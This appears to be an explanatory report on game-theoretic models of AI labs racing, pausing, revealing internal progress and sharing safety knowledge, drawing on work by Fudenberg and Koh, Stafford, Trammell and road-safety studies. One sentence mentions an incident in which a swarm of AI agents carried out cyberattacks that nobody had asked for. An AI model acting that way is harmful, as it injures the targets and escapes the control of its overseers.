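For example, suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year, so it reaches 50% after about 2.3 years. Beyond that point, continuing is not worth the risk even if the rival stands still, and it is worth less if the rival is advancing too. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, no equilibrium goes past that point, because either firm can bring about a joint stop by stopping. The other would see this and have no reason to continue alone.

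Both firms would prefer to stop together much sooner. When they advance together, each firm's profit grows only 25% a year, so it is best for them to stop when the hazard reaches 25%, after about seven months. The chance of disaster by then is 12%, compared with 53% after 2.3 years. But if only one firm stopped at seven months, its rival would carry on alone to 2.3 years, and the firm that stopped would face the same danger and earn less.

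In this example, development ends at exactly 2.3 years in every equilibrium. With other profit functions, it may end earlier, but never before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never begun development. Perfect observation therefore limits how early development can end, but stopping at that limit can still be far more dangerous than what the firms would choose together.

### When news of a stop arrives late

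Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Their main example keeps the profit effects at 50% and 25%, with a discount rate of 10%. It sets the hazard rate at a constant 100% a year, if we take their unit of time to be a year, so a continuing race would last one year on average before disaster. Because the hazard rate is already above 50%, both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other perfectly.

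| What happens | Value to a firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gives up 0.44 if its rival never responds, but it gains a great deal if the news arrives before a disaster. In this example, stopping first is worthwhile if the average delay is less than 15 years. The delay can be this long because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of a response in time makes it worthwhile. In general, a firm benefits from stopping first only if news arrives at a rate of at least r × α/(λ − α + β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

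If news is slower than that, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, but neither firm can move them from racing to stopping by acting alone.

If news is faster, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, though not necessarily at the same time. Each would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second pulls ahead until it learns that its rival has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way. It tends to be short when detection is fast, because the lead is then worth little, while joint racing destroys value at a rate of 75% a year. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in detection.

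### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm knows that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival is what game theorists call a "crazy type", which never stops racing. A firm facing this doubt can stop when a rational rival would, keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, or race forever.

When the average delay is two years, the chance that the rival is rational divides the example into three zones:

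- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Rational firms may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop.
- Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would race until it heard the news, so two rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever.

In the top zone, two rational firms could still race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper limit on the probability of this. That limit is close to 100% just above the boundary and about 4% when there is a 50% chance that the rival is rational.

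Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner, but it also undermines a plan to stop at the same moment, because a side loses less by waiting for proof. The table shows both effects when there is one chance in twelve that the rival is rational. The loss of 0.44 is then eleven times as likely as the gain, so stopping is worthwhile only if the gain is above 4.8.

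| Average delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.9 | 1.0 | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first can be worthwhile |

With a four-year delay, a firm that waits for proof will probably die before getting it, so it may as well stop when its rival is supposed to. With a one-year delay, the risk of waiting is low enough that neither firm will stop without proof, but the rival would still respond too slowly for a firm to benefit from stopping first. This remains true until the delay falls to about seven months.

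The required chance of a rational rival is low in this example because the danger is extreme. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 5% likely to be rational, however fast detection is. If the hazard is 60% a year instead of 100%, that minimum rises to 13%.

In June, Anthropic promised to stop once others had verifiably stopped. In this model a rational firm would do that anyway, so the promise could help only by making rivals more confident that Anthropic will act rationally. If every company makes the same promise, one of them still has to stop first. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised this point in September when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

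*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan, and Anthropic has committed on its own to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators continuing access to a company, much like that of employees. The later steps include limits on the rate of progress and require coordination, first between companies and then between governments. Anthropic's commitment therefore improves detection more than it slows the race.

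### Pausing while safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that a stop is permanent. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. The safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Both firms are in danger while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, so a pause does not end the danger until the threshold catches up.

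Fudenberg and Koh compare two complete plans, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while before waiting for its rival or for safety to catch up, unless it does better by racing forever. Once the firms are level, they advance along the threshold at speed g. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are too far ahead of safety for waiting to be worthwhile.

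Suppose the discount rate is 6% a year, profits grow by 4% a year when both firms go at full speed, and g is 0.5. If both firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow at half that rate, 2% a year, with no danger. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 times current profit. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.04 + λ) times current profit. This is 50 times current profit when there is no hazard, and it falls below 25 times once the hazard exceeds 2% a year.

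Above 2%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may not do so. The equilibria also depend on how much each firm's own progress affects its profit. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α of 10% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β of 6%, which leaves the net growth of 4%.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Profiles that are equilibria |
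|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 33.3 | Racing |
| 3% | 25 | 20 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 25 | 12.5 | Pacing |

With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2% here. This is also the point where the two firms together become better off pacing. If one of two level firms breaks away at full speed, it sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as if both had raced and earns at least as much. It can therefore guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does, so it will pace only if pacing is worth at least that much.

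The racing profile remains an equilibrium for values of the hazard λ up to the upper cutoff of (1 − g)α, or 5% here. If a firm's rival is level with it and racing, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival still sets the frontier. A leading firm can reduce the danger temporarily by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. Meanwhile, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Against a rival that will race regardless, waiting is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

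So between 2% and 5%, two firms that both prefer pacing may still race, because each expects the other to race. This resembles the middle region of the two-speed game, except that the firms can now see each other's speed and respond.

Threatening to race does not make pacing possible at lower hazards. If both firms plan to pace until one breaks away and then race forever, the plan works only when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which gives the same lower cutoff. Firms that cooperate may also not choose the safest outcome. At a hazard of 3%, both firms in this example could earn more by taking long turns at risky development beyond the threshold than by pacing.

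### Faster safety progress

A higher g lowers both cutoffs, so it favours pacing. If safety rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall from 2% and 5% to 0.4% and 1%. Firms that pace then give up less growth, because they can advance almost at full speed.

If the hazard is constant, racing stops being an equilibrium when safety progress is fast enough. At a hazard of 3%, for example, this happens once g, the rate of safety progress, exceeds 0.7. But a technology just past the safety threshold may be only slightly dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also study a hazard that starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily as the technology moves further past it. If this hazard rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium at any rate of safety progress below full speed.

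This happens because faster safety progress reduces both the danger of racing and its profitability relative to pacing. Racers pull away from the threshold more slowly, so they spend longer at low levels of danger. If one year of full-speed development beyond the threshold adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard, and the other numbers from the example stay the same, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. If it adds half a percentage point, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 but not when g is close to 1.

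### Work that the rival cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, then becomes public and starts to bring profit and danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but it cannot catch up while the first firm stays at full speed.

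In the example with a 3% hazard, secret racing with a lag of L years is worth 50 − 30e^(−0.02L) times the profit when the new work first becomes public. Pacing is worth 25 times the profit, so it remains an equilibrium only if the lag is at most about nine years. This limit depends strongly on the hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
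| 2.1% | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 9.1 years |
| 4% | 23 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

These lags are long because everything in the example changes slowly. If the discount rate, the profit effects and the hazard were all ten times as high, as they might be for a fast-moving technology, a nine-year lag would shrink to 11 months. Joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every lag, even when the hazard is high.

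Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. But the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it develop AI faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator can therefore shorten the delay before rivals learn of a firm's progress without passing on everything it sees, provided that rivals trust its judgement.

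Companies have also begun to publish measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged a shared safety measure more urgent.

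Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This resembles the pacing profile, but the safety threshold would rise in steps as researchers reached each milestone.

Such limits work only if rivals can tell who has reached them. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to a limit than it is. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement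 learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without changing the published number.

### Does a pause end the danger?

The two models differ most in their assumptions about existing technology. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that only development is dangerous, so a joint stop makes both firms safe immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that technology above the safety threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

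This changes the incentive to stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider what would happen in the first model if the danger persisted after a stop and safety never improved. A firm would then stop only when the rate at which its progress raises profit fell to

(growth of the hazard rate per year)/(r + λ)

The firm must now bear the existing danger whether or not it stops, so only the additional danger from further progress discourages it. The firms in the earlier example stopped after 2.3 years, but now they would never stop. The hazard grows by 40% a year, so this fraction can never exceed 40%, while progress raises profit by 50%. More background danger weakens their reason to stop, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

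Safety progress gives firms a reason to wait, but only if the wait is short enough. In the pacing example with a 3% hazard, two equally advanced firms above the threshold prefer to pause if safety will catch up within about five years, and to keep racing if it will take longer. Restraint is therefore easier to begin early, before the technology has moved far beyond what people can make safe.

The length of a pause also matters in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading AI developer and a follower six months behind. If takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, the chance of global catastrophe is 6.7% when both sides keep to a 24-month pause and 2.3% when they keep to a 36-month pause.

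AI development probably involves both sorts of danger. Amodei was partly prompted by an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Halting development would not have made those agents safe, because they already existed. But he argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, a danger that slower development could delay.

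The assumption of a permanent stop also fits AI poorly, since a company that pauses can start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is more realistic on this point. If stops are reversible, the 2.3-year limit in *Racing to Ruin* no longer holds. Threats to resume development could sustain an earlier stop, but they could also keep the race going longer.

### More firms and unknown hazards

When firms observe each other perfectly and stops are permanent, the limit on the race holds for any number of firms. If one firm stops at the critical point, the others see it, and each knows that the remaining firms would see its own stop too. The last firm has no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove their results on delay, trust and pacing only for two firms. More rivals would probably make trust harder to establish, because the danger continues if even one firm never stops. If each of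 four rivals has an independent 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is about 66%.

In both models, only the leading technology creates danger. If firms close behind the leader also added to the danger, one firm stopping would make the race safer for the firms still in it. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage those firms to race for longer.

The firms also know the hazard and agree on it. In the first example of a permanent stop, each firm can bring about a joint stop once the hazard reaches 50%, because its rival will then want to stop too. If the rival believes the hazard is only 40%, it will carry on alone. For a while, a rational but optimistic rival behaves like one that never stops. Felstead suggests that each AI company may believe it is more careful than its competitors, which would give each a reason to keep going.

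Racers with the same uncertainty could also become bolder over time. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so the average is 3%. After 30 years of racing without a disaster, the lower figure would look more likely, and the average would fall to 1.9%. In the pacing example, pacing can be an equilibrium at 3% but not at 1.9%. Neither model includes this learning.

Whether a leader gains from slowing down can depend on how its rival will respond. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In the pacing profile, a leader also lets its rival catch up, but because it expects the rival to pace once they are level. Amodei expects the rival to keep racing, and a leader facing such a rival gains from waiting only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

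## Does safety knowledge that everyone has make the race safer?

In the two-speed game, the risk of going fast is fixed. Suppose a researcher finds a way to lower that risk and tells both racers at once. The direct effect is that the same choices become less dangerous. But the racers may also respond to the lower risk by choosing a more dangerous option than before, which economists call risk compensation.

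The next table shows the two-speed game at several levels of risk. The technology becomes safer from top to bottom.

| Risk of going fast | What both racers do | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Go slow | 0% | 5 |
| 18% | Match each other's speed | 0% or 33% | 5 or −3.19 |
| 15% | Go fast | 28% | −1.94 |
| 10% | Go fast | 19% | 0.25 |
| 5% | Go fast | 10% | 2.56 |
| 1% | Go fast | 2% | 4.50 |

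If the knowledge cuts each racer's risk of causing a disaster from 15% to 5%, only the direct effect matters, because both racers go fast with or without it. The chance of disaster falls from 28% to 10%, and each racer gains 4.5.

If the knowledge cuts the risk from 25% to 10%, it makes both racers worse off. At 25% both held back, but at 10% going fast is the dominant strategy, so the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 19% and each racer's payoff falls from 5 to 0.25.

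### Why better technology can hurt the people who use it

A person acting alone cannot lose from a free safety improvement, because they can always carry on as before. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, show that the same holds for a group if nobody's care affects anyone else, but that an improvement can leave everyone worse off if one person's care does affect others.

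In one of their examples, people take precautions against a disease that takes 10 years of healthy life from each victim, until a better treatment reduces the loss to 9. Suppose first that a person's risk depends only on their own precautions. They respond to the treatment by taking 10% less care, and their chance of catching the disease rises from 20% to 30%. Their expected loss from the disease rises from 2 years to 2.7, but the effort they save is worth 0.95 years to them, so they are better off.

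Now suppose that 70% of the protection comes from other people's precautions. Everyone again takes 10% less care, and the chance of catching the disease rises from 10% to 13%. Each person saves some effort but suffers from others taking less care, and each person's total loss, including effort, rises from 1.45 to 1.535.

So accidents may rise after a safety improvement because the people it was meant to help have chosen a little more danger in return for something they value. The rise does not prove that the improvement has failed them. In the two-speed game, though, racers get nothing in return for the added danger when both speed up.

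### A safer technology and a more dangerous race

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their game between a technology leader and a laggard. They vary the risk of the most powerful version each state can build and hold the risk of the safer version at 5%. When enmity is 0.3, the states' behaviour changes at two points:

- If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both use the safer version.
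- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the safer version while the laggard waits. If they draw level, both use the most powerful version.
- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.

Solving the game with their numbers gives the chance that a race with a leader and a laggard ends in disaster.

| Risk of the most powerful version | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
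|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 4% | 32% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

At an enmity of 0.3, making the technology safer does nothing at first, because nobody is using the most powerful version. The chance of disaster then jumps twice as the states become bolder, reaching about 18% just after the second jump. After that it declines, because the states have no bolder option left. Even when the most powerful version is as safe as the cautious one, the race is slightly more dangerous than at the start, when neither state would deploy anything until the gap closed.

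At an enmity of 0.6, the shifts come at about 34% and 31%, and the peak is about 33%. Losing is so bad for these states that they use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so cutting its risk from 30% to 15% halves the chance of disaster between them. The same improvement quadruples the chance of disaster between the milder rivals. Safety knowledge is more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because milder rivals have more restraint to give up. Even so, greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

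Stafford and colleagues prove that the race can become riskier in this way when neither state is ahead. Their proof applies when the safer version carries little risk and the chance that a level-1 version achieves nothing is neither very high nor very low. Their calculations suggest that the pattern is also common when one state is ahead, and that it still holds if even full mastery of the technology leaves some danger.

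These figures are again for the safest equilibrium. In a worse one, two level states with an enmity of 0.3 both use the most powerful version at a risk of 25%, and their chance of disaster is 26% instead of 9%. Any reduction in the risk then helps them from the start, because risk compensation is a danger only for rivals who were holding back.

Stafford and colleagues gave autonomous weapons as a possible example in 2022. They wrote that the major military powers had not fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared that mistakes would kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Partial progress on safety might convince governments that such weapons were safe enough to deploy while substantial risks remained.

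### How compensation can erase a breakthrough

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, from a 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, racers can adjust their risk in small steps. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets every company align many of its AI systems with little loss of performance, yet the systems companies deploy a few years later are just as risky as before.

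In the model, each company faces a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer product. But it can instead accept more risk and build a more capable product than its rivals. If every company does this, competition can cancel the whole gain in safety.

The economist Philip Trammell explains in *Notes on risk compensation* why the offset can be complete even without a rival. A single laboratory chooses a level of capability C, given the amount of safety work S that others have done. Its expected payoff is

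e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the value of surviving, where k is how much better life without the technology is than a catastrophe. The laboratory does best by setting C equal to S − k, or by building nothing if S is less than k.

If k is 0, the laboratory sets C equal to S, and the chance of survival is always 1/e, or about 37%. If safety work doubles, the laboratory doubles its capability, and the risk stays the same. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming. Safety work reduces the risk of adding capability, so the laboratory adds more, just as a shopper might respond to cheaper carrots by buying more carrots and the same number of potatoes.

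Safety work does more harm than that if life without the technology is better than a catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical case. Suppose k is 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

The laboratory gains at every step, because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. Others who would die in the catastrophe may value the safety more.

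The last column shows what happens when capability has a limit. Once the laboratory reaches it, the laboratory cannot respond to further safety work by increasing capability, so survival becomes more likely. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety are already there, so any safety improvement makes their products less dangerous. More cautious companies are further from the boundary and can still compensate by increasing performance. The two-speed game also has a boundary, since a racer that is already going fast cannot go faster, which is why lowering the risk from 15% to 5% helps. A safety improvement could also help companies push the boundary outwards, and then even companies at the boundary would compensate to some extent.

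### Is a net increase in risk likely?

Modeling Cooperation says that a breakthrough can make the race more dangerous overall only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines the winner. The group considers these conditions "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

This caveat matters less for the model by Stafford and colleagues, where a state has at most two versions to choose from. A slight fall in risk can make the state switch from a cautious version to a much more dangerous one, whereas a company that can adjust in small steps might become only slightly bolder. Some real choices are gradual, such as how many days a developer spends on a test, while others are all-or-nothing, such as whether a government removes the human operator from a weapon. Risk can still rise overall when choices are gradual, as Trammell's example shows,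 because the result depends on how quickly danger grows with capability.

Another condition is that the racers are holding back. One reader of Trammell's essay doubted that AI developers were doing so, and thought the world might stay close to full speed throughout, in which case safety work would simply help. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but expected more if future systems offered enormous benefits at a large risk. If AI companies slow down, as several of their leaders proposed in September 2026, they will have more room to speed up again.

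Racers that are not at full speed may also compensate only partly, as the laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* did when they increased their safety research.

### How large an improvement has to be

A large enough improvement avoids the problem, because an option with almost no risk does little harm even if everyone chooses it. How large it must be depends on how careful the racers were before. Suppose that going slow carries a 2% risk for each racer instead of none, so two slow racers face a 4% chance of disaster. If safety knowledge makes both go fast, the race becomes safer only if the knowledge also brings each racer's risk of going fast below 2%. Even cutting that risk from 25% to 3% would leave the race slightly more dangerous than when both went slow.

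Safety knowledge also tends to come in stages, so a technology that will eventually be safe may have to pass through a stage where it is just safe enough for racers to risk using it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the results would substantially reduce the danger.

Waiting to share safety knowledge prolongs the danger if the racers are already going fast. Suppose a researcher can cut the risk of going fast by 60%, but does not know whether that risk is now 15% or 25%. If it is 15%, the racers are already going fast, and sharing lowers the chance of disaster by 16 percentage points. If it is 25%, they are holding back, and sharing raises the chance of disaster by 19 points because it leads them to speed up. A researcher who cares only about avoiding disaster should share if the racers are at least 54% likely to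 be going fast already. Finding out whether they are may therefore be more useful than getting a better estimate of how well the method works.

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the cautious option safer. Suppose that going slow carries a 10% risk for each racer and going fast carries a 22% risk. Going fast is then dominant, and the chance of disaster is 39%. If research cuts the risk of going slow to 2% but doesn't change the risk of going fast, going slow becomes dominant and the chance of disaster falls to 4%. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest making a less powerful version safer, so that states will choose it over a more capable and riskier one.

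Hoy and Polborn draw a related distinction between driving safety features. Better brakes may help an attentive driver avoid a crash, so they can encourage attention. Rumble strips at the edge of a road wake a drowsy driver, so stopping for a rest matters less.

Racers may also believe that a method works better than it does. If the risk in the two-speed game is really 25% but both racers think new knowledge has cut it to 15%, both go fast and face a 44% chance of disaster. The knowledge has no direct effect on the risk here, so its only effect is compensation. One of Trammell's readers concluded that when people overrate a safety measure, it is worth telling them how little it has achieved.

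### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The study of risk compensation began with cars. Peltzman and Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, recall that Peltzman's 1975 study found no overall reduction in deaths from seat-belt regulation, which he attributed to more reckless driving. He argued that extra deaths among people outside cars cancelled out the benefit to people inside them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) disputed his conclusion, noting that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among people inside cars.

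Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most later tests of car-safety policies also found some offsetting behaviour. But those tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to separate a change in driving from other causes of accidents.

Later reviews suggest that compensation is often small. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten found that helmet wearers cycled more safely, although this may be partly because careful people are more likely to wear helmets.

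Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, also appears to have a large net benefit. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) found average reductions of 38% to 75% in the types of crash it is mainly meant to prevent. They warn that results varied widely between studies, that safer drivers may have been more likely to buy the system, and that the studies may have missed long-term changes in driving.

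On balance, this evidence suggests that compensation usually reduces a safety gain without reversing it. This is consistent with an older review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, which concluded that road users sometimes offset the intended effect of a safety measure.

Most drivers, however, are not competing for a prize. They gain only a few minutes by driving recklessly, so they are close to the point where extra speed is worth nothing. Professional racing drivers have much more to gain. Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they found that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, which was not enough to increase injuries.

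Pope and Tollison studied NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Henderson and Globerman, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, report that the restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but led to more accidents per race. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), the danger to spectators and pit crews also increased. Drivers kept most of the restraint's benefit and shifted some of the risk to other people.

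The offset was larger in Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is close to the complete offset in the safety-performance tradeoff model, and it occurred among competitors who faced much of the danger themselves.

None of these studies involves a disaster that ends the race for everyone. Accidents in motor racing are frequent enough for drivers to learn how much a device protects them. Racers who face a disaster that can happen only once must rely on estimates, so they could take more risks because of protection that does not exist.

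The studies also mostly follow people who were already driving, cycling or racing, so they correspond to the fall in risk from 15% to 5%, where both racers were going fast from the start. They therefore cannot show how often a safety improvement persuades people to begin a dangerous activity. Trammell gives aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once aeroplanes had become safe enough for large numbers of people to fly, later safety work made each flight much less dangerous.

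## When does a racer gain by giving safety knowledge away?

A racer that finds a way to make its work safer can keep the method to itself or give it to its rival. If an accident by the rival would harm the racer too, the racer has a selfish reason to help prevent one by sharing the method.

Suppose both racers in the two-speed game go fast, each with a 15% risk of causing disaster, so each has an expected payoff of −1.94. One of them then gives the other a method that cuts the other's risk to 5%. The chance that both avoid disaster rises from 72% (0.85 × 0.85) to 81% (0.85 × 0.95), and the giver's expected payoff rises to 0.19, although its own work is no safer.

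The method might also help the rival win, for instance by saving it months of testing. But the giver would still gain if its chance of winning the prize fell from 50% to anything above about 24%. In general, let the gift lower the rival's risk from p to p′ and the giver's chance of winning from w to w′. The giver gains if

(p − p′) × (wV + L) > (1 − p′) × (w − w′) × V

The left side is the value of avoiding a disaster, in which the giver would lose its expected share of the prize and suffer the shared loss L. The right side is the value of the lead given up, which matters only if the rival doesn't cause a disaster anyway. The giver's own risk drops out because it scales both sides equally. For example, if the giver has already used the method to cut its own risk to 5%, sharing it raises the giver's payoff from 0.19 to 2.56, and the break-even chance of winning is still 24%.

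The table shows how far the giver's chance of winning could fall from 50% before the gift stopped being worthwhile. The rival's risk starts at 15%.

| Rival's risk after the gift | Break-even chance, shared loss of 20 | Break-even chance, shared loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 47% | 49% |
| 10% | 36% | 44% |
| 5% | 24% | 39% |
| 0% | 12.5% | 35% |

A racer can therefore gain from sharing even if it gives up a large lead, as long as the improvement in safety is also large. When the improvement is small, it can give up very little. For example, if the rival's risk is only 0.1% and the method halves it, sharing benefits the giver only if it loses less than about an eighth of a percentage point. So a racer's willingness to share depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its rival is.

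The two racers' combined payoff doesn't depend on who wins. If their speeds stay the same, sharing safety knowledge raises that payoff whenever it lowers the risk, even if the giver would refuse to share without getting something in return.

The calculation also assumes that the rival is already going fast. If both racers are holding back at a 25% risk, a method that cuts the rival's risk to 5% leads the rival to speed up, and the giver's payoff falls from 5 to −1. The giver also gains less if only the winner can cause a disaster, because the gift then helps only when the rival wins. The gain is 1 instead of 2.13, and the giver's break-even chance of winning is 35%. If the two racers' failures always coincide, the gift prevents no disasters unless the giver's own risk is already lower than the rival's.

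### Safety work that protects a reckless rival

A racer can also help its rival by putting effort into safety that it could have put into winning. In the first model in Grace's spreadsheet, two players each divide their effort between safety and capability. A player's chance of building AGI first depends on how its capability work compares with its rival's. Each player's safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of its rival's. The outcome depends on who wins and how safe the winner is.

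The player's best choice in Grace's example is to put all its effort into safety, even though Grace chose settings that sound like a strong case for racing. The rival puts all its effort into capability. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, and only half of that work protects the rival. AI is also fairly safe to begin with. If it is not aligned, meaning its goals do not match what people want, there is a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance that the world gets locked into something mediocre. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a victory.

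A rough calculation shows why. Suppose doom is worth nothing and an unaligned AI that avoids both bad outcomes is as good as the best possible future. If neither player works on safety, the expected future is worth about 86% of the best one, whoever wins. If the player works only on safety, the rival is certain to win but is halfway to full safety, and the expected future is worth about 91% of the best one.

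Losing the race does the player little harm because the rival's victory is nearly as good as its own. If a victory by the rival were worth only half as much, the expected future would be worth about 65% with no safety work and 45% with full safety work, so giving up the race to work on safety would be a mistake. The result therefore requires low enmity and a rival that uses the safety work. Grace describes the models as flawed in many ways.

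### Who pays for safety that protects both?

If one racer's safety work protects the other, each may leave the work to its rival. To study this free riding separately, suppose that the racers' speeds are fixed and they choose only how much to spend on safety. If they spend x₁ and x₂, the first racer's failure probability is

q₁ = e^(−(x₁ + kx₂))

where k is the spillover, from 0 if safety work protects only the racer that does it to 1 if it protects both equally. The second racer's failure probability, q₂, has the same form. Losses are additive, so every accident costs each racer 20, and the first racer's total cost is

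x₁ + 20q₁ + 20q₂

If the first racer spends one more small unit, it lowers its own failure probability at the rate q₁ and its rival's at the rate kq₂. It therefore saves 20q₁ + 20kq₂ per unit spent, and should keep spending until this saving falls to 1. The racers are identical, so both end up with the same failure probability q, where 20q(1 + k) = 1. This gives

q = 1/(20(1 + k))

If two racers chose their spending together, they would count the losses to both, or 40 per accident. They would reduce the failure probability to 1/(40(1 + k)), which is half what it would be if they chose separately, at any spillover.

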